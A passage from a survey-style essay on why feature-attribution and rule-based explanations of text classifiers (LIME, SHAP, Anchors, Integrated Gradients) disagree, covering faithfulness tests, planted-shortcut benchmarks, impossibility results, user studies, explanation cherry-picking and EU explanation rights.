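*LIME-LLM* instead keeps the text fluent. It chooses which words to keep, and a large language model fills the gaps. For each text it produces 20 rewrites, half of which should preserve the predicted class and half of which should change it. It then fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does.

The experiments used BERT classifiers and 150 texts, 50 each from SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The table gives the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance.

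| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three datasets, but LIME's results look suspicious. *LIME-LLM* says LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA because broken sentences provide no signal. Without a signal, however, LIME should score about 0.5. The lower score means LIME usually ranked the marked words below the others, which requires a misleading signal.

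One possible cause is that LIME explained the wrong class. Its software explains class 1 unless the user chooses another. In CoLA that class normally means "acceptable", but all the test sentences were unacceptable. Reversing the scores would turn 0.255 into 0.745 and 0.336 into 0.664, both higher than LIME-LLM's results. This error would also account for the score near 0.5 on SST-2, where half the sentences belong to each class. This is only a guess based on the pattern of scores, but it makes the comparison with Partition SHAP seem safer than the one with LIME.

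High agreement with human annotators also doesn't show that an explanation reflects the classifier. A language model that has to change a sentence from positive to negative will naturally replace the words people associate with sentiment, so some of the resemblance to human judgement may come from the language model. The result also depends on which language model is used. On SST-2, it was 0.68 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.58 with GPT-4.1.

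### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Variation between runs of the same method limits how closely two methods can be expected to agree. If two runs of LIME on the same text have a correlation of 0.64, even a noise-free method that measures the same thing would have a correlation of only about 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with a single run. A fair comparison would run each method at least twice and report how well the runs match.

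Noise may be a problem in the older studies. Lai et al. and Neely et al. both used 1,000 altered copies per LIME explanation, a fifth of the default, on reviews that could have well over 100 words. Many of those words have almost no effect on the prediction, so their importance ranking could easily change from run to run.

But noise can't explain all of the disagreement. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT involve no random sampling when the baseline is fixed, as it was in the experiments by Neely and colleagues. The tau between the two methods on SST-2 still fell from 0.87 for the BiLSTM to 0.05 for DistilBERT. In the tabular study by Thackshanaramana, the variance between repeated KernelSHAP runs was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models.

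*LIME-LLM* reports 30 runs of LIME with different seeds. The 95% confidence intervals for LIME's scores against the human annotations were at most ±0.003. This suggests that the average scores are stable, but individual lists of words could still have varied a good deal.

Findings conflict on whether Anchors returns the same rule each time it is run on the same review. Cesarini and colleagues report that changing the random seed did not change the rule for any review in their sample of 50. But when Lopardo and colleagues ran Anchors 100 times on one review, it returned at least ten different rules. Perhaps the seed that Cesarini and colleagues changed did not control how Anchors generates altered copies of a review.

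If anchors do vary that much between runs, some of the disagreement between LIME and Anchors comes from that variation. LIME matched the model's top words about 95% of the time on the logistic models that Lopardo and Garreau tested, so noise in LIME can explain very little of the disagreement. Comparing LIME with a single anchor per review would not separate the variation among anchors from disagreement between the two methods. Running Anchors several times on each review would show how much disagreement remains when the rule is stable.

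## When explanations disagree, can we tell which is right?

Two explanations can agree and both be wrong. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models to rely on words they had planted, then checked whether explanation methods ranked those words highest. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had identical precision on all nine datasets, but on short film reviews with one planted word, each ranked that word first only 29% of the time.

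Someone can also deliberately exploit a weakness that explanation methods share. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and KernelSHAP in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the unrealistic altered copies that both methods use. As a result, neither method's explanation reveals the discrimination.

Disagreement doesn't show that an explanation is wrong either, because two different explanations can both be correct. In the running example, "good" is one correct explanation, and "not" together with "bad" is another. To find out whether an explanation is accurate, we have to compare it with the model.

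### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues' test creates a model whose most important words are known. They add made-up words to copies of real texts and let those words determine the label. Adding these copies to the training data increases its size by 20%. In the simplest version, each class has its own marker word. In a harder version, the marker only counts if another special word is also present. In the third, the order of two words determines the class.

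Two checks show whether a model uses the planted words. On test texts that all contain these words, models trained on data containing them were right more than 99% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

The table shows the share of planted words in IMDb film reviews that each method ranked first, or in the top two for the two-word versions.

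| Model and method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
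| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

No method is best on both models. Gradient length works very well on BERT, but on the LSTM it tends to find only one of two planted words. How well a method finds one planted word is also a poor predictor of how well it finds two.

Small changes to a method's settings can greatly affect its accuracy. A word's gradient is a vector, and scoring the word by the average of the vector's entries instead of the vector's length lowers precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. In one test on BERT, LIME found 88% of the planted words when it replaced removed words with the unknown-word token, but only 62% when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, appears in BERT's training data for the task. Increasing the number of altered copies LIME makes of each text from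 100 to 1,000 helped, especially on long texts, but going to 3,000 added little. The older studies that used 1,000 copies therefore probably found the strong words, even if their rankings of weak ones were noisy.

These results come from one trained model per setting, and the test included neither SHAP nor Anchors. The test would also need a small change to evaluate rules fairly. The planted label is random, so in about half of the texts the original words already support the same class, and a rule made of those words could be valid. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version that would suit Anchors better, in which the planted words always contradict the original label, and the results for scores were very similar.

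A planted word decides the label, which makes it an unusually strong signal. A method that finds it may still miss weaker evidence, but one that misses it is unlikely to be good at finding ordinary words. Planting words is a more realistic test than the ℓ-index, which needs a linear model with a known ranking.

### Deleting the important words

Planting words tests a method, but it doesn't show whether one particular explanation of an ordinary prediction is right. Deletion tests attempt that. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, defines two of them. If $m(x)$ is the model's probability for the predicted class and $r$ is the set of words in the explanation, then

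$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the chosen words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so a low value is good. To test a list of scores, the benchmark selects the top $k$ words, where $k$ is the average number of words that human annotators marked in that dataset. It can also average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to avoid depending on a single cutoff.

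A different kind of test, called infidelity, uses the scores themselves. It deletes a set of words $D$ and checks whether their scores add up to the fall in output:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\Big(\sum_{j \in D}\phi_j - \big[m(x) - m(x \setminus D)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

The earlier model returns 0.9 for "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", and otherwise 0. For a review with all three words, the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.117 for "very", and the rule is {very, good}. To compare the two explanations, we can turn the Shapley values into a set by keeping the two highest-scoring words, and turn the rule into scores by giving each of its words 0.45. The infidelity figures are averages over the six ways of deleting one or two of the three words.

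| Test | Shapley values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Words kept or deleted | good, nice | very, good |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.140 |

The rule scores better on sufficiency because it was chosen to be sufficient. It scores badly on comprehensiveness because removing "very" and "good" leaves "nice", which keeps the output at 0.7.

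The Shapley values' better result on infidelity is just as predictable. With three words, KernelSHAP's regression gives all six deletions equal weight, so Shapley values have the smallest possible error among scores that add up to 0.9. But which explanation does better on a test can depend on the deletions used. If the test deletes only one word at a time, the rule has the lower error, 0.042 against 0.063.

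### Which test fits the explanation?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these conflicts can occur between any two of the three tests. They construct a model with four features and three lists of scores for the same prediction. One list has the lowest infidelity, another the best sufficiency, and the third the best comprehensiveness. The model is an ordinary one in which adding a feature never lowers the output.

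Some researchers argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim about the model, and a list of words doesn't. The list could mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to produce it. The right test therefore depends on how the reader will interpret the explanation.

This argument seems right, but it applies unevenly to scores and rules. An anchor comes with an explicit claim, its precision, which anyone can check on new altered copies of the text. An exact Shapley value is correct by definition as an average, so a deletion test can't refute it, but the test can refute a reader's interpretation of it, such as "the top two words are enough". A developer could abuse the argument by choosing the claim after seeing which test the explanation passes, so the claim has to be stated before testing.

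Results on trained models conflict too. *DeepFaith* (2025) applies ten faithfulness measures to text classifiers trained on film reviews and news. In one comparison, LIME did slightly better than feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, when words were inserted in order of importance (0.89 against 0.83, where a higher score means the output rose faster). Feature ablation did much better when words were deleted instead (0.20 against 0.55, where a lower score means the output fell faster). Neither result shows which method is more faithful in general.

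*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with both theory and examples, that rankings of methods on insertion and deletion tests are also highly sensitive to what replaces the deleted features. LIME and SHAP can disagree because they remove words differently, and a deletion test meant to resolve such disagreements also depends on how it removes words.

A score's size and sign can also differ in reliability. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested scores for 116 features inside a language model by changing those features directly. In the linear version of the experiment, the size of the SHAP scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26, but their signs correlated with the direction of the effects at −0.05. For the linear probe's weights, the correlation with direction was 0.41. These were internal features, not words, so the figures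 don't carry over directly to word scores, but they are a reason to test signs separately.

Retraining avoids the problem of broken text. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from the data, trains a new model and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after random removal. This takes a lot of computation. The new model may also rely on other words that carry the same information, so a small fall in accuracy would not show that the explanation of the old model was wrong.

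### What the impossibility theorem says

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on the reliability of any scoring method that is complete and linear, which includes two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

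The task is to work out from the scores how the model responds when one feature changes near the input and the others stay fixed. For example, a user may want to know whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer for every model that behaves one way, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance for every model that behaves the other way. Then, for any way of reading the scores,

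$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If a user is guaranteed to recognise rising models 90% of the time, they can be guaranteed to recognise falling models at most 10% of the time. Someone who ignored the scores and guessed "rising" 90% of the time would do equally well.

Two models with a single feature can receive the same importance score even if they respond differently to small changes in that feature. Suppose the TF-IDF entry for "cheap" is 1 in the review and 0 in the baseline. The first model returns the entry unchanged. The second model's output rises to 1.5 when the entry is 0.5, then falls to 1 when the entry reaches 1. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 for the review, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Yet raising the entry slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. The proof uses the same idea. It fixes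 the model's behaviour near the input, then adjusts it elsewhere to produce any chosen score.

The theorem needs a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of models flexible enough to allow those adjustments. Two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood are enough. The counterexamples are therefore simple, which *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) misses when it summarises the theorem as showing that linear models can't capture very complex ones. The theorem also doesn't compare two methods, so it doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey say it does.

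The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on every model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but not on text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did better than guessing on the images.

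The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, though the authors say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. In text, a feature that records whether a word is present has only two values, but the same problem arises. "Great" and "cheap" have the same Shapley values in the model that needs both words as in the model that needs only one, although deleting one of the words changes the prediction only in the model that needs both.

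The theorem does not apply to rules because an anchor has no numbers to add up. This does not mean that rules do better at the task. Anchors have their own limits, as the earlier theorem by Günther and colleagues shows.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations when features are continuous. In one of their examples, detecting sensitivity to ten features with over 90% reliability takes about 20,000 evaluations, even if the model's output can't change too fast. Questions about words can take very few. For example, one can find out whether deleting "cheap" changes a prediction by deleting it and running the classifier again.

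### Is the disagreement about the model?

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two scoring methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices: how they define an absent feature, which baseline and path they use, and how they generate altered copies. Otherwise, they write, disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model". They propose four steps:

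1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as words or single occurrences.
2. Compare their definitions of absence and their baselines.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a run with more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps reveal no mismatch.

With their default settings, LIME and Anchors fail the first step of the protocol because they explain different outputs and remove different units. The protocol would therefore detect the earlier disagreement over a repeated "very".

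The protocol works less well after that. Even if both methods use the predicted class, delete whole words and run without sampling error, they still give three scores and a one-word rule on the running example. Under step four, this would count as a substantive disagreement, although both explanations are right. The protocol was written for scores, so comparing scores with rules also requires asking whether the two explanations are supposed to measure the same thing.

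The principle behind the protocol is also a little too strong. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of disagreement. If two methods remove features the same way, any difference between their scores comes from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. If they treat interactions the same way but remove features differently, the difference comes from dependence between features in the data. So a disagreement caused by the methods' choices can still reveal that the model's features interact.

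### Looking for regions of agreement

GRANITE uses this result to divide the data into regions where the explanations agree. One of its examples is the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where $x_2$ is 1 or −1 equally often. A method that looks at $x_1$ alone gives it a score of zero, because its effects cancel out on average. A method that measures its effect with all the other features present gives it $3x_1x_2$. If we split the data by the value of $x_2$, both methods give $3x_1$ in one region and $-3x_1$ in the other.

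The same idea connects scores with rules. Reviews for the running model can be divided into those that contain "good", those that contain "not" but no "good", and those that contain neither. In the second group, only "bad" affects the output, so any sensible method will give it all the credit. In the other two groups, the output never changes. The review "The food was good, the service was not bad" belongs to the first group, where every word scores zero. The reason for the prediction is instead the description of the group, "contains good", which is the rule that Anchors returns.

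Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement only between scores, so this link to rules is an inference from a toy model. A real text classifier has thousands of words that could define a region, and each split leaves fewer documents to estimate the scores from. The algorithm also searches for agreement, so it can be expected to find some. It is useful for showing where a single list of scores is a fair summary.

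### Telling equally accurate models apart

An accurate explanation should change if the model starts to use different features, even when its predictions stay much the same. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make this one of their principles for evaluating explanations in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well on the same task. On this view, explanations that vary between retrained text classifiers may still be accurate, because each model may rely on different words.

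Measures that compare an explanation with a reference can miss such differences. Rawal and colleagues consider two linear models with similar predictions, one with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. An explanation gets a perfect score for both models on all six agreement measures from Krishna and colleagues, as long as its two feature scores are positive and the first is larger. The measures don't reflect that the first feature matters relatively less in the second model.

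Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the top features help to predict the model's output. It takes the $n$ highest-scoring features, finds real data points with similar values for those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbours match the prediction being explained. AXE uses only real data, so the attack on LIME and KernelSHAP described above can't work against it in the same way, and Rawal and colleagues report that it detected such manipulation every time. AXE needs only a set of features, so in principle it could also test the words in an anchor.

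But AXE can fail when words tend to occur together. If "waiter" and "table" nearly always appear together and the model uses only "table", an explanation that names "waiter" will predict the model's output almost as well as one that names "table". AXE would give both explanations similar scores, whereas deleting each word in turn would show which one the model uses. Rawal and colleagues also limit their work to tabular data, where finding neighbours is easier than among long documents.

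### Training models to be agreeable

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) train the model so that its explanations conflict less, instead of choosing between them. During training, they penalise the model both for errors and for differences between the scores from plain gradients and those from Integrated Gradients. They tested small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features.

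On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods used in training rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training didn't use, rose from 56%, barely above chance, to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on a dataset of electricity prices, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

Consensus training could increase agreement by making the explanations meaningless, so Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, at least one of these features appeared in LIME's top five 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. Random scores would have put one there more than 98% of the time. For SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset, consensus training reduced the figure from 43.1% to less than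 1%.

This is decent evidence that the explanations still ignore useless features. It doesn't show that they rank the useful ones correctly, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. They also found that their training made the networks closer to linear. That could be a benefit, since different methods should agree on a linear model. But making the networks more linear with weight decay hardly improved agreement, so linearity can't fully explain the improvement from their training.

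Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy once a model has been trained to produce it. The model may have become simpler, or it may have learned to behave in ways that suit the two methods. The rise in agreement for SmoothGrad and LIME is more convincing because the training did not target them. But they also estimate how the model behaves near the input, so they could make the same errors. The explanations describe the new model, so they can't resolve a disagreement about one already in use. A stronger check would combine this training with the planted words used by Bastings and colleagues. If the explanations agreed more but found the planted words less often, the agreement would be misleading.

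## What does disagreement mean for critical uses?

People who meet conflicting explanations of a prediction often choose between them by personal rules of thumb. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had often met disagreement, and also surveyed researchers and practitioners online. Of the fourteen survey respondents who had encountered disagreement in their own work, seven used rules of thumb, such as preferring the most recent or best-documented method. Five had no way to resolve it ("no clear answer to me", one wrote), and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups, which make up twelve of these fourteen people.

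Survey participants also saw pairs of explanations for a neural network that sorts criminal defendants into high and low risk of reoffending. When they thought a pair disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

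Relying on intuition is risky, because explanations are partly meant to reveal when a model is doing something unexpected. Suppose two methods explained the atheism classifier that relied on "Posting", but only one listed that word. A user who kept the more plausible explanation would discard the one that exposed the fault.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

A more objective test is whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the model will do next. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted a model's behaviour on unseen cases more precisely, and with less effort, from anchors than from linear explanations or no explanation. Precision covers only the cases where users feel able to make a prediction, which suits anchors because users can wait for a case that matches the rule. This measure is reasonable if staff can pass the other cases to someone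 else, but less so if they have to judge every case.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested 32 trained undergraduates on a neural sentiment classifier for film reviews and an income classifier for tabular data. Participants predicted the model's outputs, saw explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. They had to answer every time. The models were wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't do well just by guessing the correct label. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and the average rating participants gave the explanations out of 7.

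| Explanation | Text: change | Text: rating | Tabular: change | Tabular: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.8 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.9 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Four methods together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.5 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.1 |

Only LIME on tabular data produced a clear improvement. The intervals for text are wide enough to include a useful gain, so the study doesn't rule out that explanations of text classifiers help, but it gives no good reason to assume they do. The last row, which combines LIME and Anchors with a similar example and an edited input that changes the prediction, comes closest to testing the effect of showing scores and rules together.

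Satisfaction surveys can also mislead. Users rated LIME almost a point higher than Anchors on text, although neither measurably helped them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that users predicted better with explanations they rated higher.

One of their test items shows how an anchor rule and LIME's importance scores can fail differently. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" made the prediction negative. The anchor was {bittersweet}, so it doesn't apply to the changed sentence and gives no help in predicting the result. LIME gave the three replaced words tiny weights and the baseline a large one, which wrongly suggests that the prediction would stay positive. For a critical use, the anchor's failure seems safer, provided the user notices that the rule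 no longer applies.

Newer work adds little evidence from people. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher satisfaction with SHAP than with LIME or Anchors on two medical datasets, but the ratings came from a language model simulating the user. Three experts evaluated *XALIGN*, which displays rules and scores together. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure.

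### What a single explanation can hide

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to select referral letters for urgent review. The classifier marks a letter as urgent if it contains "sepsis", or both "fever" and "private". It might have learned the second condition from years in which the hospital saw private patients sooner. One letter reads "Fever since Monday, possible sepsis, private patient".

Anchors returns {sepsis}, with a precision of 1. A doctor would probably find this correct explanation reassuring. But the classifier would have marked the letter urgent even without "sepsis", because the patient has private insurance. Without that word, it would not have marked the letter urgent for a patient with a fever but no private insurance.

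The scores do reveal the model's use of "private". This model has the same structure as the running example, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for "sepsis" and 1/6 each for "fever" and "private". The positive score for "private" should prompt an auditor to investigate, although it doesn't show that the word affects the prediction only in combination with "fever". A chart limited to the highest score would omit "private", as the anchor does.

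Importance scores can hide which words are enough to trigger a decision. Suppose a manufacturer's classifier sends a complaint to senior staff if it contains both "legal" and "action", or both "burned" and "child". In a complaint with all four words, each word has a Shapley value of 1/4. A model that required all four words would give the same scores, and so would one that required any one of them. The scores therefore don't show that "legal" and "action" are enough, so someone relying on them could miss that a customer who threatens legal action over a late delivery is treated as urgently as one who reports a burned child.

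An anchor can show this only if it contains the right pair. Both {legal, action} and {burned, child} have a precision of 1. If Anchors picks between them at random, one run has a 50% chance of returning {legal, action}, and five runs have a 97% chance of returning it at least once.

Repeated runs wouldn't help with the hospital letter, because {sepsis} is always the shortest rule. Instead, the auditor could delete "sepsis", check that the letter is still classified as urgent, and run Anchors on the remaining text. The new anchor would be {fever, private}. This method can miss rules that share a word with the first anchor, so it doesn't guarantee a complete list.

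### Whoever picks the method can pick the explanation

The hospital could publish the anchor and the manufacturer could publish the scores, and neither would be saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways to exploit this freedom to choose an explanation without changing the model or the data. A provider can switch to another explanation method, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it produces a convenient explanation.

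All three work for text. LIME's bandwidth can change the sign of a word's score, and the precision threshold in Anchors can determine whether a repeated word appears in the rule. Random variation between runs is just as useful, because the five runs that give an auditor a 97% chance of seeing {legal, action} give the manufacturer the same chance of getting {burned, child}, if it prefers to show that rule.

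Goethals and colleagues illustrate the problem with one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. They used ten algorithms to search for a counterfactual explanation, a set of changes that would have led to approval. One algorithm found none. Of the other nine, one changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed almost everything, including sex and age. A lender could get any feature it liked into the explanation by choosing which algorithm to use.

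Whether disagreement between explanations matters depends on who chooses which one to give. Goethals and colleagues borrow a distinction from Bordt and colleagues (2022) between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, such as data scientists debugging their own company's model, nobody has a reason to hide anything, and several explanations may help. In an adversarial context, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who suspects discrimination, the two sides have different interests. Goethals and colleagues list motives a provider may have for choosing one explanation over another, including avoiding liability, promoting its own beliefs and making more money. The best-studied abuse is "fairwashing", or making an unfair model look fair.

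A provider that controls the model can also train several equally accurate models and keep the one whose explanations look best. This would not necessarily reduce accuracy, because models with identical predictions can have quite different SHAP rankings.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that it is very hard for an auditor to detect a provider cherry-picking explanations. They call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's stated criterion ranks another available explanation higher. In one experiment on income data, the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, while 8 of the first 100 revealed the cherry-picking.

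That auditor knew the stated procedure in full. Random variation hides the selection from an auditor who knows less. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that avoided sensitive features with runs that didn't, using different random seeds. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average. An auditor therefore can't assume that cherry-picked explanations will look worse than others.

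Even when an auditor can reproduce every published explanation, the provider may have tried other settings first without reporting them. The provider can also choose a criterion after seeing the results so that its preferred explanation ranks first.

These experiments concern counterfactual explanations of tabular data. Scores and rules are open to the same abuse, but to different degrees. An exact Shapley value is fixed once someone has specified the output, the units and what counts as an absent word, whereas several anchors can be equally good even after all the settings are fixed. Agreeing on settings in advance should therefore restrict providers more when they publish exact scores than when they publish rules.

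### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but it doesn't require feature importance scores or extracted rules. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

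The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

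The Court's suggestion is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to LIME or Anchors, and the difference matters most to people who receive an unfavourable decision. Suppose a hospital letter says only "Fever since Monday" and the model doesn't mark it as urgent. As with "The food was bad" earlier, every altered copy gets the same prediction, so the LIME scores are all zero and the anchor is arbitrary. But the model would have marked the letter as urgent if it had included the word "private". A patient who wants to challenge the decision needs to know that, and methods that only delete words can't find it.

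The phrase "actually applied" may also be a problem for post hoc explanations. A score can reflect mistakes that the model makes only on broken text, as the score for "Tastes" did in the beer example. It is doubtful that such a score describes what the model did with the person's own data.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right doesn't, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision based on an AI system's output. It gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system must provide them. These systems include those used for emergency patient triage, filtering job applications and credit scoring. A system that only sorts complaints to a manufacturer probably wouldn't be covered.

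Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on which systems are classified as high-risk, so anyone relying on it would need to check the dates in the amended text.

Hinns and colleagues point out that neither law limits the kind of model an organisation may use. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that the AI Act implicitly requires decisions that people can contest, and that post hoc explanations don't make this possible. On this view, someone who challenges a LIME explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model.

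That objection is fair for a surrogate model but not for an anchor, which is a claim about the classifier's own predictions. Anyone who can query the classifier can test an anchor, but most patients and customers don't have that access.

### Tools that combine the two forms

Several tools are designed so that users don't have to choose between scores and rules. FRED, for example, gives word scores, the small set of words described earlier, and counterfactual examples, which are the altered copies that change the prediction with the fewest changed words. For the hospital letter, FRED's set would be {sepsis}, which omits the second route. But its scores would include "private", and its counterfactual examples would show that deleting both "sepsis" and "private" makes the letter non-urgent.

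This works well because the letter has only seven words. By default, FRED makes about 3,000 copies and changes each word with a probability of one half. For a text of 100 words, even the least altered copy will typically have about a third of its words changed. A counterfactual example for a long document is therefore unlikely to resemble the original.

FRED can replace words instead of masking them. It picks replacements with the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment, so "great" might become "awful". This makes a word's influence easier to detect, but the score then measures the effect of reversing the word's meaning rather than masking the word.

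Lopardo and colleagues' claim that FRED is significantly more faithful than LIME, SHAP and Anchors looks too strong given their results for RoBERTa on IMDB reviews. When only the selected words remained, the model's confidence fell by 0.20 for FRED's masking version and 0.35 for LIME, but FRED had selected 6.9% of the words and LIME 3.8%. The version of FRED that replaces words also selected 3.8%, and confidence fell by 0.45, a worse result than LIME's.

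*XALIGN* leaves the comparison to the user by showing rules from a random forest next to scores from LIME and two versions of SHAP. Each row of its display is a feature, and each column is a range of values. Colour shows the average score, and the size of a square shows how many rules use that range. On the German Credit dataset, all three scoring methods agreed about the feature "other installment plans" but the rules suggested the opposite, so a user who had seen only the scores would have had no reason to be cautious.

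A contradiction in this display may not reflect a contradiction in the model. The size of each square depends on the number of rules, not on how many cases they affect, so a condition deep inside many trees can produce a large square but change few predictions. The rules also describe the whole model, unlike an anchor. The display has so far been used only for tabular data, and applying it to a text classifier with thousands of words would require some way to choose which rows to show. Even with tabular data, the expert without a background in explainable AI found it hard to connect the rules with the scores.

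ProfileXAI runs SHAP, LIME and Anchors on each case, automatically selects one explanation, and uses a language model to write it up for the intended reader. Automatic selection is convenient, but it hides any disagreement between the three methods. Infidelity, one of the measures Corrales and colleagues use, isn't defined for Anchors because a rule has no scores, so it can't help to choose between a rule and a list of scores. For a critical use, a tool that shows the disagreement seems preferable.

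### What to do in practice

It makes sense to start with the question the explanation has to answer, and to write it down before seeing any results. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, raise the general issue of what makes an explanation good. For a particular decision, it is often possible to be more specific:

| What someone needs to know | What to use |
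|---|---|
| Which words counted for or against the decision? | Importance scores with their signs |
| Which words were enough for it? | A rule with its precision |
| What would have changed it? | Edited copies of the text, including copies with added words |
| Does the model treat private patients differently? | Many pairs of letters that differ only in that respect |

The last question is about the model's general behaviour, and no explanation of a single letter can settle it.

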